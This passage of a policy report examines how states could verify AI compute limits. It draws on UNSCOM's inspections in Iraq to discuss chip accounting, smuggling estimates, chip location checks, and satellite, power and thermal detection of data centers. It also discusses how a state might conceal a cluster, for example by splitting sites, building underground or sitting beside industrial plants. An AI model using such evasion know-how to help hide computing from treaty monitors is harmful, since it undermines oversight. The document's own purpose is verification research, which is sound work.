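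| 13–14 August | Iraq invites the inspectors back, blames Kamel for hiding information and drops its threat |
| 17 August | Iraq admits that it filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents |
| 20 August | Inspectors take possession of a large cache of documents |

Iraq made its first admission five weeks before Kamel left, when the growth medium was the main thing it had not explained. Iraqi officials had also been bargaining, offering in May to address the biological question if the inspectors first closed the chemical and missile files. The material balance therefore led Iraq to admit that it had made germs for weapons, but not that it had loaded them into bombs.

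Iraq made the second admission before the UN inspectors had spoken to Kamel. Their chairman met him in Jordan on the way home. Kamel's defection apparently prompted the admission, because the Iraqi government could not know what he had already told others and preferred to confess first and blame him.

The documents also changed what inspectors knew about other fields. Faced with papers from the cache, Iraq admitted that its program for VX, a nerve agent, was much larger than it had declared that spring.

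### How far accounts, documents and insiders can be trusted

Site visits settled little in either country. The experts who toured Biopreparat's institutes in 1991 could not prove that anyone there made weapons, and those who visited al-Hakam in 1994 drew the wrong conclusion. The strongest evidence came from documents, from people who had worked inside, and from counting a material the plants consumed.

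These sources also have limits. UNSCOM could count Iraq's growth medium because Iraq had bought it from foreign suppliers, whose records UNSCOM could request. The Soviet Union had a large biological industry of its own, so foreign analysts had few import records to compare with hospital needs. The Iraq Survey Group (2004), the American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion, found that Iraqi scientists had also worked on producing their own growth medium in the 1990s to get around sanctions.

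A state can also falsify its records of what it has destroyed. Iraq declared that it had destroyed 89 missiles in 1991, when it had destroyed 83. It inflated the figure to hide that it was making its own engines for missiles of this type. Iraq had destroyed many items without inspectors present, which made such claims very hard to check. In its final accounting, the United Nations (1999) said that it could not draw up a material balance for the biological program because it had no firm basis for either side of the balance.

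The United States and Britain later made the opposite mistake from the inspectors of April 1994. They treated materials that Iraq could not account for as a sign that it still had weapons, and went to war in 2003 partly on that ground. The Iraq Survey Group found no stockpile. It reported troubling signs that Iraq meant to resume its biological program one day, but no direct evidence that Iraq had used its home-made medium to grow anthrax after 1991. A gap in a country's account is a reason to ask for an explanation, which may be lost records or a clumsy attempt to destroy evidence.

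Insiders can be wrong or dishonest. An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball told German intelligence about mobile germ laboratories that did not exist, and the United States repeated the claim to the Security Council in 2003. Pasechnik and Alibek were more credible because they had held senior posts, defected separately and agreed on the main points, and the Russian president then confirmed the program. Documents can also be misleading if the people who wrote them were lying to their superiors, as in the 1990 letter to Gorbachev.

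An analyst could probably account for AI chips better than UNSCOM accounted for growth medium. Bacteria eat growth medium, so Iraq could claim that hospitals had used it up. Chips are expensive, come from few firms, and remain after a training run, so an inspector with access could ask an owner to produce them. The owner might say the missing chips had failed and been scrapped, much as Iraq said it had destroyed its missing missiles, but would then have to explain why so many had failed.

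The greater difficulty is the size of the civilian market. Twenty tonnes of growth medium stood out because Iraq's hospitals needed so little. The medium-sized hidden project described earlier would need only about 5% of the computing power that Broadcom alone shipped to Google in one quarter of 2026. A state could buy that many chips through a cloud company with real customers and use them for a secret model, as the Soviet Union used institutes that also did real biology. A perfect count would then find every chip where the company said it was, and analysts would have to distinguish permitted from forbidden computation inside a known building.

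## Counting the chips

In chip accounting, analysts track AI chips the way UNSCOM tracked Iraq's growth medium when it investigated al-Hakam. They estimate how many chips the producers have sold, subtract those with a known owner, and ask who has the rest.

### From sales to a remainder

The supply chain is narrow enough to make counting practical. TSMC makes most of the advanced chips and, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. A government with access to these firms' records could count chips as they left the factory.

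Outside analysts don't have that access, so they work from sales. The researchers behind Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public database, first estimate how many chips each vendor has delivered, mostly from its reported revenue. They convert the chips into H100-equivalents and then assign them to owners, using company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. Subtraction gives the remainder:

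untraced chips = chips sold − chips assigned to an owner

The sales figures can include chips that are not yet running. Vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, so months may pass before the chip runs anything. Epoch AI leaves out chips that Nvidia and others have made but not yet sold.

Koopmanschap and Barten did the subtraction in July 2026 with Epoch AI's data.

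| Category | Millions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| All chips sold | 20.2 | 100% |
| Traced to a company | 15.7 | 78% |
| Sold to China, company not specified | 1.12 | 6% |
| Other owners | 3.36 | 17% |

The last two rows together make up the remainder, about 4.5 million. For China, the analyst knows the country but not the company. Most of the "other" owners are not hiding anything. In this group, Epoch AI lists smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, projects backed by governments outside the United States, businesses that buy their own chips, and national laboratories.

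Epoch AI keeps a separate catalog of large data centers, but the sites in it house only 15% of the total, or about 3 million chips. For most of the rest, an outsider knows whose chips they are but not which building they are in.

### Chips or H100-equivalents

The "chips" that Koopmanschap and Barten count are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google holds around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. It also puts China's share at just over 5%, which is consistent with 1.12 million out of 20.2 million (5.5%).

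Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s, while an A100, the Nvidia model before the H100, counts as about a third of one. Inspectors therefore shouldn't expect to find 20.2 million physical chips. An agreement that counted physical chips would also treat a TPUv7 and an A100 alike, though the TPUv7 is about seven times as fast by Epoch's measure.

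### What a small error could hide

A 1% error in the total is about 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough for two of the medium-sized hidden projects described earlier or twenty of the small ones.

Real errors have been larger than that. On 15 April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) corrected its data after failing to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips properly from the "other" category. The mistake had made both that category and the world total about 1 million H100-equivalents too high, or around 5% of the total. An analyst who treated the remainder as suspicious at the start of that month would have been looking for about 1 million H100-equivalents that did not exist. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the database without saying when they took their figures from it. If they did so before the correction, the true remainder is nearer 3.5 million than 4.5 million.

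Even the chip holdings of well-known companies are uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs amount to almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a confidence interval from 3.1 to 4.5 million. That interval is 1.4 million wide, nearly three times the size of the largest hidden project considered here.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. This is a reasonable guess at how many chips have no known owner, but a hidden cluster could be larger because it could also include traced chips. A government could take over chips that belong to a well-known company, or a company on the list could quietly resell some of its stock, and the chips would still be counted as traced.

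The stock of AI chips also grows so fast that any total is soon out of date. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a world total of just over 15 million in January 2026, and three months later Epoch AI's figures implied about 20 million. If the percentage error in the count stays the same, the number of chips that could be missing grows with the stock.

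### What open records would add

Governments that cooperated could count chips much better than outsiders can. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China take joint control of AI chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centers too large to hide, and the governments could trace the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. If the total stock is 20.2 million H100-equivalents, the missing 1.5% would be about 300,000.

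The project's own supplement on covert projects estimates a slightly different quantity, the computing power China could divert if it started a year before the deal, did the job competently and gave the United States no unambiguous evidence. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by the project, quotes the answer as between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power, with 80% confidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that the United States finds the project later. That fits the range because the scenario assumes the world will have about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029, and 1.5 million is less than 1% of that. By comparison, 1.4% of today's stock is under 300,000. The project says that members of its team had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

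The supplement's estimates assume that the United States carries out the plan competently. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a podcast on Plan A gives another encouraging figure, that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centers that states could declare. But that figure describes a time when hardly anyone is trying to hide chips from a treaty, and it may not hold once a treaty is in prospect. The remaining percent or two also matters much more if one government holds all of it than if it is spread across forgotten servers in thousands of offices.

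### How many chips smugglers have moved

Smuggling chips into China is the best-documented kind of secret procurement, though the motive is usually profit. Smuggled chips don't add to the world total, because Nvidia has already recorded their sale, but they end up with someone other than the recorded owner.

Epoch AI combined two methods to estimate that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. For the first, its researchers added up public allegations about chips leaving legitimate supply chains and got nearly 300,000. They lowered this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, they multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each seller handles, added an amount for buyers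 who don't use a middleman, and got about 700,000.

The two results are close, which is somewhat reassuring, though both used a few of the same press reports. The first depends heavily on the share of smuggling that has been discovered. The researchers assume about 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, partly because investigators detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. Nobody knows whether they detect chip smuggling as often as tax evasion.

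Earlier estimates were just as uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000 (CNAS, 2025). It estimated that these chips provided 10% of the training compute China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%. Since the end of April 2026, Epoch AI's database has had a separate category for smuggled chips, but it is off by default, so the chart's Chinese total excludes them unless users turn it on.

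### What exposed them

In the largest case, US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sold $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which passed most of them on to China. Epoch AI estimates this at about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment specifies only $510 million worth that reached China, in April and May 2025. Prosecutors say the front company had nowhere to store or use so many servers, which an analyst without subpoena power could also notice. Export officials had put a hold on the front company's shipments long before the public heard of the case. Much less has been settled in court; one plea deal covers 1,776 H100s.

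In another case, reporters used import records, which showed that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by late 2025. Nvidia's own catalog of the company's sites listed about 86,000. Even with two good sets of figures for a single firm, the result is ambiguous, because the missing 50,000 might have gone to China, or been in storage or transit. Nvidia said its staff had visited repeatedly and found the chips "where they are supposed to be", according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* (2025). Epoch AI's model allows that none of the chips were diverted.

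Trade statistics can reveal a discrepancy, but they don't identify the companies involved. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the smuggling cases, the $3.2 billion difference would buy between 65,000 and 180,000 H100-equivalents if every server held AI chips. Epoch AI says only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling. Countries' trade figures often disagree for other reasons, such as goods passing through a port without entering the local economy.

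Smaller shipments are harder to find. C4ADS, an American research group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025 (C4ADS, 2026). They were worth $13.4 million in total, an average of about $270,000 each, which is roughly the price of one server with eight H100s. A project that assembled 100,000 chips one server at a time would need 12,500 such deliveries. Chinese institutions had also bought chips as part of much larger contracts, through companies without the usual credentials.

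Other evidence came from people in the trade. In 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on documents and sources, that smugglers had brought more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China after the US tightened its controls that spring. Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China* adds that Chinese distributors began selling the B200, one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, in May. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) counted six news outlets with independent evidence of large-scale smuggling, and noted that Singapore had arrested three people over servers worth $390 million. One broker's order for 2,400 H100s was so large that Nvidia required its own staff to check the installation, but the order still went through.

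Chinese documents revealed two cases. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported, based on investment approvals, tenders and company filings, that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in data centers in the deserts of western China. Such plans are weaker evidence than a delivery. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed servers with Blackwell chips in a data center, although the US does not allow the sale of these chips to China. An ninh Thủ đô, a Vietnamese newspaper that summarized the story, says the information was in documents submitted to Chinese regulators that month, and that one of the companies is a subsidiary of a Tokyo-based firm. Nobody has publicly explained how the chips entered the country.

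Some buyers of smuggled chips named them in official filings. Selling these chips is not illegal in China, so the buyers had to hide them only from Americans, and some made little effort to do so. A secret government project would have no reason to publish a tender or file a form where a reporter could read it. Epoch AI's researchers similarly note that brokers are visible because they have to find customers, while a buyer who arranges everything internally leaves journalists much less to go on. Known smuggling cases therefore probably make detection look easier than it would be against a state.

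### The American spy agencies' chips

The United States also buys chips in secret. In May 2026 the press reported a secret US government request for $9 billion worth of chips for its spy agencies. The Supermicro case and Google's Omaha site suggest a cost of $18,000 to $45,000 per H100-equivalent, so $9 billion would buy between 200,000 and 500,000 of them. The upper figure is as large as the largest hidden project considered here.

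A Chinese analyst working from public sales figures would probably not have spotted such a purchase. The chips would appear as ordinary Nvidia revenue, and the analyst would assign them to whichever cloud company or contractor took delivery, or leave them among the "other" owners. The request shows that enough money to buy a frontier cluster can be a small part of a vendor's revenue, and that a leak may reveal the purchase before chip counting does.

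### Rented chips

Even an accurate count of chips by owner doesn't show who is using rented chips. Epoch AI assigns a chip to the cloud company that owns it, not to the customer who uses it, and its total for China leaves out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. A state could train a model on chips in Malaysia that every database correctly lists as belonging to a Malaysian firm.

Much of this is legal. US export rules deliberately allow companies to build and run clouds outside the controlled countries, as Nvidia pointed out in defending Megaspeed. Chinese firms have also bought chips through third-country subsidiaries, many of them in Southeast Asia. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reported in June that purchase orders to the region had surged over the previous year, though nobody knew how many chips had gone to Chinese firms. The US Commerce Department had just issued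 guidance on the gap, but it let firms that had already bought chips without a license keep using them until further notice. The Department's 16 November rules on remote access address renting more directly.

The cloud company has the best record of a rental, and analysts studying a known building should judge how far to trust the company's customer checks. Chip accounting can only list countries whose data centers hold far more chips than local customers seem to need.

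### Chips made in China

The count is weakest for chips that China makes itself. Nvidia has to report its revenue to American investors, and Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, publishes its unit sales in its annual report. But for Huawei, the largest Chinese maker, Epoch AI combines outside analysts' estimates. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' rated speed, so the evidence is now poorest for the largest part of the country's supply.

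Estimates of Chinese chip production differ enough that a large project could go unnoticed. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites reports that Huawei aimed to make 400,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025, while US officials thought it could make no more than about 200,000. The higher figure is a target rather than a forecast, and many of the chips have defects, but the two figures still differ by about 200,000 chips for one company in one year. A state-run cluster using domestic chips would also involve no foreign invoices, smuggling or American prosecutions that could expose it.

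Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to be feasible today, and they expect this to hold for some years. But foreigners cannot check what a known Chinese factory produces or to whom it delivers. Sales of high-bandwidth memory offer a partial check on production. If only three companies, none of them Chinese, make this memory in quantity, their sales to China limit how many chips it can finish, apart from those made with stockpiled or smuggled memory.

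Foreign factories can also make chips for a buyer they don't know about. CNAS noted in 2025 that American authorities were investigating TSMC over chips it had made for Huawei. So even the records of TSMC, the most important producer, may not show who a chip is really for.

### Chips sold before an agreement

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if the US and China agreed to track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored building, they would need to search for hidden chips only at the start, because no new ones could be diverted afterwards. The difficulty would be the existing stock of more than 20 million H100-equivalents, which companies sold before anyone had to record where the chips went.

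A state that expected an agreement would have a reason to set chips aside before signing it, so the AI Futures Project's estimate starts a year before the deal. An analyst should keep older sales records, since later ones will not cover chips a country bought before it had to declare them. The usual counts also leave out gaming chips, which some AI developers use. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude them too, and leave open whether they could be used to break a limit.

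### Checking where a chip is

A chip that could prove its location would fix many of these problems. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include a registry of chip locations. In 2024, Asher Brass and Onni Aarne proposed a way to check such a registry. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending its message, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. If the server were in Singapore, such a reply would show that the chip was not in mainland China.

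This would show that a chip was still in Malaysia, but not who was using it or for what. Owners would also have to cooperate, at least by keeping the chip connected. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software of this kind that customers could choose to install, but a smuggler would not install it. If checks were compulsory, a chip that stopped responding would be a reason to inspect it, though some would stop because they had broken or a bank had disconnected them for security.

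The United States has so far relied mainly on sellers to notice suspicious buyers. In May 2025 BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, published guidance on how companies divert advanced chips. It lists eleven warning signs in a buyer's behavior, according to WorldECR (2025), a trade journal. A month earlier, Singapore had warned companies not to use the city to get around other countries' controls. The 2026 guidance on Chinese subsidiaries did not add a requirement for chip makers to check where their orders end up, as FDD complained.

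The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would go further by making the Commerce Department require location checks on controlled chips before export. Even a strict American rule of this kind would cover only the chips that American companies sell under license. It would not cover Huawei's chips, and it would cover American chips already in use only if their owners could be made to add the location-checking software.

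## Looking for the building: power, heat and construction

A cluster missing from the chip count still has to be housed somewhere. A large one needs a great deal of electricity and a way to get rid of heat, and both take equipment that satellites can photograph. In rough order, builders clear the land, put up a hall, and install substations, generators and cooling units. Once the chips are running, the site gives off heat and draws power day and night. All of these signs also have innocent explanations, and most are harder to detect at smaller sites.

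### Cleared land

Data halls are wide and low, and the equipment around them takes up more ground. Khazna, a company building a data center at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, planned 100 megawatts of capacity on 100,000 square meters, about fourteen soccer fields. In free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, whose pixels are ten meters across, a plot of that size covers about 1,000 pixels, enough to show when builders strip the soil and when they put on the roof.

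Outsiders have a long time to notice a new data center. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, most take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. Clouds can block a satellite's view for weeks, but rarely for the whole of construction. In images taken before the roof goes on, the layout of the foundations may suggest how many rows of racks the hall will hold.

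Cleared land is weak evidence of a data center, since warehouses, factories and housing estates start the same way. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for cataloging AI data centers describes a search in Madison County, Mississippi. The researchers knew from The New York Times that Amazon had data centers there. They found a large area of freshly cleared land, looked closely at the buildings, and recognized the design from an Amazon site in Indiana. Analysts looking for a hidden project would probably have neither a tip about its location nor a known design to compare.

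FAS doubts that analysts could find even a very large data center from images alone, because the buildings are so generic. Analysts can still find data centers by chance, as Epoch AI's researchers did when they came across new Amazon and Microsoft ones near a Meta site they were looking for in New Albany, Ohio.

Images are better for checking an owner's claims about a known site. On 15 October 2024 Khazna announced it had broken ground at Ajman, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows disturbed soil inside a marked perimeter. On 21 April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company first promised to open by the third quarter of 2025, then moved the end of the initial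 phase to December 2026.

### Substations and power lines

Utilities send large amounts of power at high voltage because this requires less current, so the wires lose less energy as heat. Servers run on far lower voltages, so a site that takes tens of megawatts from the grid needs transformers to step the voltage down, usually in a substation close by. In the United States a substation typically looks like a gray slab covered with metal frames, boxes and cables. In China and the Gulf it is often inside a building, though power lines may still lead to it.

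The size of a substation gives a rough idea of the power it can deliver. FAS's second case was Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee. In July 2024 the city's utility published a satellite image that labeled one substation there as 8 megawatts and a planned one as 150. A third substation, which appeared later, was about as big as the planned one, so FAS's analyst estimated its capacity at 150 megawatts too, a figure the utility's announcements support. The estimate relied on the utility's label for a comparable substation nearby, which nobody would publish for a secret site.

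Smelters, chip factories and paper mills need substations as well. A substation beside a data hall may also serve other customers, in which case counting its full capacity would inflate the estimate of the hall's power.

### Generators

Data centers keep backup generators because a power cut would interrupt customers or a training run. Most are diesel units the size of shipping containers, set in rows along the building. From above they look like cooling units without fans. Hospitals and telephone exchanges have them too, though usually fewer. Bitcoin mines can stop when the power fails, so they often have none.

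In the United States, a data center's owner normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel generators, and Epoch AI uses these permits to learn the number and size of the generators at a site. The generators' total capacity often matches the site's peak demand. At some sites, and increasingly at the largest ones, it is much lower, so a short row of generators doesn't show that a site is small.

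Some owners generate their main supply on site, usually with gas turbines, whose round exhaust stacks are visible in images. Photographs taken from a chartered plane in April 2025 showed 35 turbines at Colossus, where, according to FAS, xAI had permits for 15. The company began removing the extra ones after public complaints, and a satellite image from October shows 12. The turbines stood in the open, but someone had to pay for a flight to count them. Power plants can also be some distance from the chips they supply. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how xAI put turbines for a second Memphis site, Colossus 2, across the state line. Their permits would then be in another state's files.

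### Cooling plant

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a building that draws 100 megawatts must get rid of about 100 megawatts of heat. Modern AI data centers do most of this with equipment on the roof or beside the walls. Scher and Thiergart think cooling may be the main thing that separates data centers from other industrial buildings in satellite images.

Two kinds of equipment are common. Air-cooled chillers are long boxes with many small fans, and cooling towers evaporate water and have a few very large fans. Researchers at Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that cooling capacity follows closely from the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of the unit. They use this to estimate the power of the computers inside:

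IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. The estimate of the whole facility's power is its IT power multiplied by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others.

The method has done well where the researchers could check it. At Google's Omaha site they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model gave a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit stated the towers' water flow, which converts to about 212 megawatts. Where the researchers had only a rougher figure, such as an estimate from the number of chips, the model's estimates were 77% to 118% of that figure. They had tuned the model on the same reference data, so these results somewhat overstate its accuracy. A further analysis suggests that 80% of the estimates of IT power are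 within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. According to FAS, the method gave a range of about 200 to 500 megawatts for Colossus, compared with a published figure of 300.

The worst errors come from misidentifying the equipment. When Epoch AI's researchers mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, their model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausibly high for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers are even harder to assess because they have no obvious fans outside, yet they can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as each rack gives off more heat.

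In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers who study computing infrastructure, argued that satellite images are a poor guide to computing power because they don't show the number of chips, their type or their electricity use. The cooling model estimates electricity use fairly well but helps much less with the number and type of chips. Epoch AI usually infers the chip type from the owner's recent purchases, which an analyst looking at an unexplained building doesn't know. Without the chip type, the analyst's estimate of H100-equivalents could be off by a factor of three. Fans also indicate only how much heat a site could remove, not how much it is removing, because a still image can't show how fast they turn.

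Counting fans requires satellite images with pixels about 30 centimeters across, and FAS puts the price of recent high-resolution images at hundreds to several thousand dollars each. Free images are good enough for searching a province but too coarse to show a chiller. Private analysts therefore need a shortlist of sites before they can use the cooling model. Governments with their own satellites can search more widely, but they still have to choose where to point them.

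### Heat

Thermal cameras on satellites can measure the infrared radiation that warm surfaces emit. An ordinary building heats up in the sun and cools at night. Scher and Thiergart expect a working data center to vary less in temperature over the day, because its chips and cooling run continuously. Analysts could therefore use thermal images to tell a running data center from a finished but empty one, which is hard to do with ordinary photographs.

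Commercial thermal images have only recently become sharp enough to be useful for this. SatVu (2025), a British company that sells them, released one with 3.5-meter detail that shows heat from the cooling systems and substations of a data center in Rockdale, Texas. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, SatVu claims that such images can show investors when a site starts operating. The company is advertising a service, however, and FAS still lists thermal imaging of data centers as a subject for future research. SatVu launched a second satellite in March 2026, which should provide more images for testing the claim.

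The Rockdale site also shows the limits of the method, because it is a bitcoin mine, and mining chips turn electricity into heat just as AI chips do. The amount of heat is hard to estimate too, since cooling towers carry much of it away in water vapor. A site's surfaces can therefore look cooler than its power use would suggest.

### Steady power draw

Most commercial buildings use more electricity by day than by night. A training run keeps its chips busy around the clock, so the data center's electricity use stays high and nearly constant. Koopmanschap and Barten list other customers with the same pattern, including smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, cold stores and large hospitals. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each, which is enough to power more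 than 50,000 H100s.

Utilities keep the records of electricity use, so power monitoring needs their cooperation. An American agency could get that cooperation at home. A foreign analyst could hardly expect it from a state that owns both the utility and the hidden project, and would have to estimate the load from the site's substations and power lines. Where records are available, they can reveal unusual electricity use at a building that looks ordinary in overhead images.

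### How small a site can be

Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how these signs weaken as a site shrinks. They assume about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, a little less than the 1.3 kilowatts used earlier for project sizes. They describe cooling equipment only for the three smaller sizes, so the cooling entry for 100,000 H100-equivalents is an extrapolation.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling seen from above | Similar sites | Detectable if nobody hides it |
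|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Many towers or chillers | Smelters, large crypto mines | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Crypto mines, factories, university campuses | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | With difficulty |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | Millions of commercial buildings | Hardly ever |

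At 10,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks too large for the building. The chips fit in roughly 2,000 square meters, and only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore unusual enough to justify a closer look. For 1,000 H100-equivalents, the owner would use air-cooled chillers like those at a mid-sized hospital or hotel, and for 100, ordinary air conditioning would be enough.

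The number of candidates also grows. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. They thought the figure for large sites was probably too low because it missed private company data centers and Chinese ones, and the AI building boom has since added more.

The 10-megawatt limit is based mainly on a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, who in 2025 built an image classifier to pick out data centers in satellite pictures. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below. Those four drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, so the true limit could be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. A site of 5,000 chips would fall in that range.

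Four misses are also a small sample. A classifier that could find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about one time in sixteen. Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many larger sites the classifier found, so its perfect score on them could rest on a handful. That score also doesn't measure false alarms, which matter a great deal when searching a whole country. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of 100,000 large buildings, analysts looking for one real site would have a thousand innocent ones to check.

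Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit depends on this one open study. The study shows that detection is possible at 10,000 H100-equivalents but doesn't prove that it fails below that. Intelligence agencies may do better with unpublished methods. Even so, searching for buildings would do little to enforce the lowest proposed limit on training, which a developer could exceed with a few hundred chips.

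### When the owner is trying to hide it

All these estimates assume the owner makes no effort to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that deliberate concealment is under-investigated and that what it could achieve is very uncertain. They think hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000.

An owner that generates its own electricity leaves no record with the utility. On-site generation has also become less suspicious, since some policies now encourage data centers to bring their own power. But the power plant and its fuel supply remain visible. Generating 130 megawatts from gas at 40% efficiency burns around 700,000 cubic meters a day, which in practice requires a pipeline.

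A cluster is harder to identify next to an industrial site such as a chemical plant, which already has a substation, cooling towers and a steady electricity load. Analysts can look for changes, such as new cooling units at a plant that is not producing more. They can also compare the plant's electricity use with what its products should need, much as UNSCOM compared Iraq's growth medium with the needs of its hospitals. Both methods require records of the plant from before the cluster was built.

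Splitting a project over several smaller sites makes each one harder to detect but gives searchers more sites to find. If a project spreads 100,000 chips over 20 sites and rivals have an independent 10% chance of finding each one, they have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one. With a 1% chance per site, that falls to 18%, so the outcome depends heavily on the chance per site, which nobody knows. Finding one site would not reveal the rest, and analysts would have to work out which buildings belonged to the same project. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* counts buildings as one site if they are less than about 10 kilometers apart and share an owner or operator, so it would not link the sites of a project scattered on purpose.

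*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 study of how states could check compliance, argues that splitting a project across sites weakens satellite detection much more than it weakens whistleblower programs, because a very scattered network would need many accomplices. It also points out that data centers contain many specialized components besides chips, so suppliers' records could reveal a building that satellite images missed. The images would be most useful where an agreement also let inspectors visit suspect sites. Inspectors could then check a building's design for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

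An underground site hides its cooling plant and roof, but the owner still has to dig it, power it and remove the heat. Scher and Thiergart note that governments already use geophysical methods to detect underground construction. Sensors can also pick up the vibration of compressors and fans, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the sensors have to be near the site. So they can help confirm a suspicion, but are not much use for searching a whole country.

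In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) judge the seabed a less likely hiding place than underground or disguised sites on land, mainly because large training runs need constant hands-on repairs. They expect an underwater data center to be easier to detect through the cable-laying ships and pressure-vessel yards used in its construction and maintenance than through its heat.

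### Ordinary commercial secrecy

American developers also hide data centers, for business reasons. Land gets more expensive once sellers know that the buyer is a technology giant, competitors watch for signs of expansion, and residents may organize against the noise. In 2018 officials in Midlothian, Texas, approved tax breaks for a data center whose developer was called Sharka LLC, and would not say who was behind it. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that it was Google. An analyst who took the shell company and the officials' silence as signs of a secret state project would have been wrong in Midlothian, and at many other American sites.

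Public lists of data centers are incomplete for the same reason. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, published when Epoch AI started its catalog in November 2025, said that the true capacity and progress of the largest sites had remained opaque. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the catalog covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a confidence interval from 30% to 79%. That is about three times the 15% that Koopmanschap and Barten reported in July. The missing sites include many below 100 megawatts, and coverage is thinner outside the United States. The gaps matter most in China, where a study by the Special Competitive Studies Project and the intelligence firm Strider Technologies, reported by SpaceNews, counted more than 250 AI data centers built or announced.

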